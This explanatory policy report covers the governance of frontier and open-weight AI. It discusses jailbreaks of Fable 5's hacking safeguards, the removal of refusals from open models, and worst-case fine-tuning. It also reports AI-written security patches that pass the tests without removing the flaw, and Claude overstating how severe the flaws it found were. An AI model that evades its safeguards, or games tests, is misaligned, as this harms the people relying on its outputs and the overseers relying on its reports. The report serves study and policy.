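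Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to controlling open-weight models because copying a file of weights requires no scarce material. Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, but they have been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out.

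How well the adaptation buffer works depends on the defence. Four to seven months may be enough for a software company to search its products with the best closed model and fix what it finds, but a hospital or a water company would need much longer to replace its old computers. Governments could make progress within months on some of the biological defences Toner suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment, if they treated them as urgent. Others she suggests would take much longer, probably years in the case of a universal flu vaccine. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation.

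A public security fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so defenders have to get the fix to users quickly as well as write it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to predict dangerous abilities before any model has them. If testers predicted an ability six months before the first closed model had it, and open models took another four months to catch up, defenders would have ten months to prepare instead of four. The second is to delay open releases for a limited time.

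Governments already affect the second delay, though often for other reasons. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was being held up in November 2026 by new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres and by OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both the limits and the measures as serious threats to Chinese developers. As of mid-October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of technical defences, support for American competitors and restrictions on government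 purchases.

China could lengthen the delay much more, since its developers make the leading open models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the proposal is aimed at the best models. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets it as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, not a decision to do so. If the final rules covered downloads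 but not API access, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to keep their best models closed.

Toner warns that even with a long buffer, defenders could face several new threats at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, excluding the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because society has little experience of adapting to that.

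### What can approval still do?

Once an open-weight model is released, no one can prevent every copy. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. It was useful to people deciding whether to run the model, but too late to affect the release.

On August 14, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks adds little time for defence compared with a normal delay of four to seven months, but it gave Z.ai a chance to find a serious problem while it could still cancel the release.

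People testing an open-weight model before release should assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws and stated no malicious purpose. CAISI tested the model with its built-in refusals intact, so it regards the results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

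OpenAI used a stricter test before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to change OpenAI's decision to release it. A test like this estimates what a skilled and hostile user could do with the weights, which a regulator needs to know. It can't cover every technique developed later, and a developer testing its own model has an interest in the result.

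Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and they resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Safeguards added after the main training failed much sooner.

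This is the most promising evidence that an open model can stay safer after release, because if a model never learned the dangerous material, its safety doesn't depend on refusals that someone could remove. But the filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. They were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

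Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Facts about a particular virus appear in a limited set of documents, whereas attackers use mostly the same programming skills as other programmers. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would also ruin its model for ordinary software work, but it could choose not to teach hacking directly. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. A regulator could require stricter tests for an open model that had received such training, or ask the developer to leave it out.

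These measures don't work if the model never goes through approval. Washington's voluntary review of frontier models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI says no current method guarantees safety for open weights, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### The case for openness

Refusing an open release also has drawbacks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model while the hospital depends on it. Open models also give customers an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. The lower price also helps attackers, who could make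 about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for $85.

Outsiders can examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers instead of relying on Z.ai's hosted version, and some safety research requires access to the weights. This scrutiny helps with later correction because many more people can look for faults, but dealing with a fault after someone finds it is difficult.

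Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, The Next Web reports. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can. Both could be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

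Developers' views on open-weight models warrant some caution. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with leading cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with those models, and Z.ai benefits when customers adopt them.

Supporters of openness often argue that a regulator should count only the risk a release adds to what people can already do. If criminals can get the same help from an existing model or a search engine, refusing to approve a new model deprives honest users of it and protects nobody. Wallace and colleagues followed this reasoning when they compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

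The principle is sound, but the result depends on the comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was much worse at building attacks than GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public. GLM-5.2 may still have added risk, because CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its external safeguards switched off, and the public gets it with them on. An attacker therefore chooses between GPT-5.5 with monitoring and a weaker model with none.

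Small additions can also accumulate. The table gives the scores of four open-weight models in Epoch AI's data from May 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

Each increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so a regulator that compared each model only with the one before could approve all four as adding no significant risk. Yet the last model scores about five points higher than the first, and the average gap between open and closed models at the time was eight points. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with a fixed danger threshold, such as whether the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The first open model to reach that threshold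 would then need the closest scrutiny, because once it is released, developers of later models with equal ability can truthfully say that their models add very little risk.

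## How quickly can a released system be withdrawn or repaired?

The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it after release. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours of an order from the US government, but took almost three weeks to restore the public one. That summer, software developers knew how to repair their products, but AI was finding security flaws much faster than people could fix them.

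### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations, to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

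Testers, including the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, had already spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks. It had told the government several times about the planned release, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

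Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, but the government acted only against Anthropic's.

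| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Jassy tells the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
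| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The directive's licence requirement covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not ban the models outright. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so Americans also lost access, although the order did not cover them. The company said hundreds of millions of people were affected, though they could still use its older models.

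A company that already knew its users' nationalities could have obeyed with a much smaller interruption. But it would have had to collect identity documents from every user beforehand, which many would dislike and some would avoid by using another company's model.

### What the two sides said

Officials feared that anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government imposed the controls "reluctantly". *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this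 when the two discussed the jailbreak.

A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told the outlet that officials had given no details in their first call and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Their accounts of the calls conflict, and neither side has released a record that would settle the matter.

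In the jailbreak, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask.

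The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the finding was narrow. But almost all of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake and also chose to show Moussouris the report. Fox Business reported that officials claimed Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If they are right, the danger was much greater than Anthropic says, but the government has not published evidence for the claim.

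Officials could reasonably have acted before they were certain. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, every day of review would have given criminals another day with a powerful hacking tool. Suspending a model inconveniences its users and costs its developer money, but the developer can restore it, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. This is a good reason to suspend a model for a few days. It is a weaker reason to suspend one for 19 days, and it fails if attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online.

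Pre-release testing could not settle the dispute because the testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, while the government objected to a narrower one. The testers established that no universal jailbreak had been found, but nobody had agreed in advance how serious a narrower one would have to be before Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Anthropic and the government therefore argued about it when the model was already in use.

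### Who should be able to order a recall?

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It complained that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and argued that no leading developer could release anything if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak.

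Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House committee hearing in July. He said the bureau had acted on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. No other department had reviewed the order, because the bureau had sent it as a letter informing one company of a new licence requirement. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve such letters.

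That shortcut helps explain how the government could act in a day. It also meant nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree the danger was real. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not designed those powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes government approval of AI in general. Its paper *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) nevertheless argues that the recall was in some ways worse than an FDA for AI would be. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies have some idea what it will ask for. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations, and other developers could not learn from those negotiations what would make a model safe enough.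 Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and wants Congress to replace it with clear rules, limits on officials' powers and a right of appeal.

Londoño also concludes that companies skipping the government's voluntary tests, set up by an executive order in June, will probably face retaliation. The recall is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before release. It is better evidence that taking part does not guarantee that a company can keep its model on the market. A developer that expects the same treatment whether or not it takes part has less reason to cooperate.

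The recall also led other companies to ask the government before releasing their systems, which became a form of advance approval. One person familiar with the recall told Axios that it had in practice created a licensing regime, because companies would not want to provoke the White House. Two weeks after the recall, OpenAI said it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

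### What it took to restore Fable 5

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14, but the talks had stalled by June 16. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts think no developer can provide such safeguards, so at least some of the delay came from disagreement about what would count as a repair.

The eventual repair was a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to understand why the old safeguards justified a recall.

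Blocking 99% of attempts would be less reassuring if attackers could keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it can see repeated attempts, and it can ban the people responsible.

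Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish what specific changes or assurances led the government to lift the restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had promised to work with officials on its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

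To avoid repeating the argument, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker has to do, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale could speed up decisions considerably, but someone independent of the developers would have to check the scores, since developers have an interest in low ones.

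### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Switching off a model does not repair the software that people might use it to attack. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so repairing the software is one of the main defences left. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find security flaws in important software before attackers do. In the project's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

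Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this code, although banks, hospitals and governments depend on it. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November 2.

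| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected by those reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, but the number without one grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This is a rough estimate, because some reports are mistaken or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch.

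Most of the delay comes from people checking the model's work. Six outside security firms reproduce suspected flaws, decide how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the remaining 28,000 or so.

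The maintainers then have to write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that high and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November they had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports.

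Organisations can fix flaws much faster in code they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses that scanned their own code with a less capable public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. These organisations have paid engineers and don't have to persuade a stranger to do the work. Finding a flaw helps most when the person who learns of it can also repair it. Waymo could update its whole fleet in weeks for the same reason.

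Having AI write patches could speed up repair, but few of the AI-written patches in one study were successful. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password-manager company 1Password, asked Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. The models often fixed only part of the problem, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

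Six difficult cases can't establish how often AI patches fail in general, and developers have since released stronger models. The partial fixes are still concerning, because a bad patch may be worse than none. It closes the bug report and makes people think they are safe, as Waymo's early school-bus update did. Skilled engineers can catch such mistakes by reviewing each patch, but open-source projects don't have enough of their time.

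### Doubts about the figures

Some security experts distrust Anthropic's data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data". He complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Researchers customarily give maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, and in May most of that period remained. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't rewrite a finding afterwards. But outsiders can't use the fingerprint to tell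 whether a finding that is still secret is real.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger with its headline numbers. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported only 27 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, although Anthropic had counted 88 with public advisories. After an update in late August, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard and 202 in the ledger.

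Garrity also found that Claude overstated the flaws' severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the findings its reviewers checked were real.

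Both could be true, because of how Anthropic defines its terms. Its rate of real findings includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. A finding can also count as withdrawn because Anthropic edited its details and gave it a new entry, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But Anthropic has since confirmed part of Garrity's criticism. Its total of reported vulnerabilities fell between October and November, after the company discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings.

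The disputed numbers matter more for judging how good Claude is at finding dangerous flaws than for judging whether repair is keeping up. Even if only half of the 5,087 reports deserved a patch, and all 629 patches fixed flaws in that half, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that needed it. If the ledger's lower count of patches was closer to the truth, they were further behind.

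### A published fix can help attackers

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability, so people who haven't updated may be in more danger than they were before the fix was released.

Attackers used to need scarce expertise and a lot of time to do this. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Two studies in 2026 measured how much faster AI could do the work.

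In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave several Claude models information about 18 public fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites and 21 for the core of Microsoft Windows. Each model had three attempts per fix to produce a working attack. A Firefox attack counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one, and a Windows attack had to work again on a fresh machine.

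Epoch AI's later study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in a more realistic test than Anthropic's. The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker and used only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The attack had to work on the complete browser and read a file from the computer of someone who had only visited a web page.

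| Study | Model | Target | Successes | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Firefox component | 8 of 18 fixes | First within an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Windows | 8 of 21 fixes | $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Complete Firefox browser | 6 of 6 releases | 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 each |
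| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Google Chrome | None | About $100,000 spent |

GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't mean it was better than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic counted individual fixes while Epoch AI counted releases. A release may contain many fixes, and an attacker needs to succeed with only one. If a model had an 8-in-18 chance of succeeding with each fix, and the chances were independent, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one fix in a release of five.

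Both studies also made attacks easier in some ways. Anthropic tested part of Firefox without the full browser's protections, and the Windows attacks worked only for someone who already had limited access to the computer. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including the test environment and early trials, before it could attack a release for $1,000. Its attacks on the latest versions also relied on another flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

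Even so, the attacks were quick compared with software updates. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study were public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla shipped them to users. Windows updates reach 90% of the computers in a typical managed fleet after about seven days, and the system forces a restart only on day 11. Hospitals and factories often take far longer because they can update some equipment only during planned maintenance.

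Criminals have started to use AI in this way. On August 31, a single operator used several hundred AI agents to attack print-management software through two flaws made public four days earlier. The agents broke into the first victim's system in under four hours. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. In November, Google found an AI tool built to analyse patches and produce attacks from them, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

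Developers can shorten the wait, and Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. That helps, but if a fix becomes public at a random point in the week and goes out with the next release, an attacker who needs two days would still be ready before the release 71% of the time, and one who needs 12 hours, 93% of the time. Ament and colleagues therefore also advise developers to keep a security fix private until they can ship it.

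Keeping flaws secret also offers limited protection. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But a programmer quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) found that his AI agents could locate a flaw before any patch was public, even when he knew only roughly what it concerned. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately among many people before releasing a fix, and one careless remark could now be enough to reveal it.

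Closed AI models largely avoid the problem of users who haven't installed a security fix. When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, every user got it at once without installing anything. Publishing details of a repaired jailbreak could still help people attack other companies' models, which may have the same weakness. For AI systems that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, each security fix leaves owners who haven't installed it exposed, as with a browser.

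### The slowest step

An organisation may have the means to detect a problem, the authority to act or the capacity to repair without having the others. Anthropic can find flaws in open-source software but has no authority to change other people's code. The maintainers have that authority but not enough time. US officials could stop Fable 5 in a day, but they had no agreed test for deciding when to let it return. Microsoft had both the authority and the engineers to deal with the Power Apps leak, but at first declined to act.

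Saving a day at any stage gets a single fault repaired a day sooner, but with a steady stream of faults, the slowest stage limits how many get repaired. If Anthropic doubled its reports to open-source maintainers from 21 a day to 42, the maintainers would probably still patch about three a day, and might patch fewer because they would spend more time reading reports. Paying another maintainer would do more good than running another scan. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* likewise finds that new models have sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities but not their repair.

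Backlogs also affect the choice between approving systems in advance and correcting them later. The earlier calculation assumed that detection and repair together took 60 days, however many systems were harmful. If overseers find faults faster than anyone can repair them, the wait grows with every new report. In that calculation, once the wait passes about six months, advance approval prevents more harm than later correction, even though approval covers only half of deployments and none of the harm is irreversible.

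## What do current laws and proposals require before and after release?

Few governments have the legal power to stop a dangerous model before release. China decides in advance whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. The United States and the European Union mostly leave that decision to developers, though both can act after release. The table compares the main rules, including some that are not yet in effect.

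| Rules | What triggers them | Layer | Who decides on release | What officials can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Leading hacking ability in a closed American model | Model release | The developer, after voluntary government testing | The order adds no power to recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Model release and internal use | The developer | Fine developers that break the law |
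| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model release | The developer | Demand documents, test a model, restrict or recall it, impose fines |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | A listed use, such as hiring | Applications | Usually the provider | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall |
| China's filing rules | Offering generative AI to the public | Public services | The internet regulator | Suspend the service |
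| India's revised advisory | Offering an unreliable AI product to the public | Models and applications | The provider | Order platforms to remove unlawful content |

### Washington's voluntary review

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026, ten days before the recall of Fable 5. Under the order, security agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified test. If the model scores above a classified threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

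A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order, by its own terms, does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Developers still have strong reasons to cooperate. By late June, officials were approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is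 now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The order sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. But lawyers at the law firm Skadden warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The recall of Fable 5 gave developers a more alarming reason to stay on good terms with officials.

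*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) therefore calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. As with licensing, officials test a model and can delay it, but a developer never gets a formal refusal that it could challenge in court.

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by August 1 and showed it to selected companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework isn't classified, but its tests and thresholds are. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers because the preview had mostly left out smaller and open-source companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote that outsiders couldn't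 tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them, but this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She suggests that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. The centres already work with the security agencies and don't depend on AI developers for money, so they could check the assessments without revealing the questions.

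The framework's biggest gap is open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with the discussions, that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability go through the review. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The exemption spares American open-weight developers a delay that their Chinese competitors don't face. But it also means the government doesn't review models that, unlike closed ones, it couldn't withdraw after release.

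The order's wording leaves two other gaps. The classified test measures hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify. The 30-day period also comes before a release to trusted partners, so a developer that keeps a model for its own engineers may ask for an assessment but never reaches the point at which the government would expect access.

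The administration is also building a system to handle problems after release. The June order created a clearinghouse to check reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. On September 29 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that its steps may later become law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

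The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, oversees the accord. It plans a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

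In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit. The companies write these standards themselves and set no date for finishing the audits. The audits might still cover internal deployment, which the government's review of new releases does not.

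### What Congress is considering

Several groups in Congress want to replace this arrangement with a law. They disagree about who should test models and how much evidence the government should need to stop one.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute in September | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
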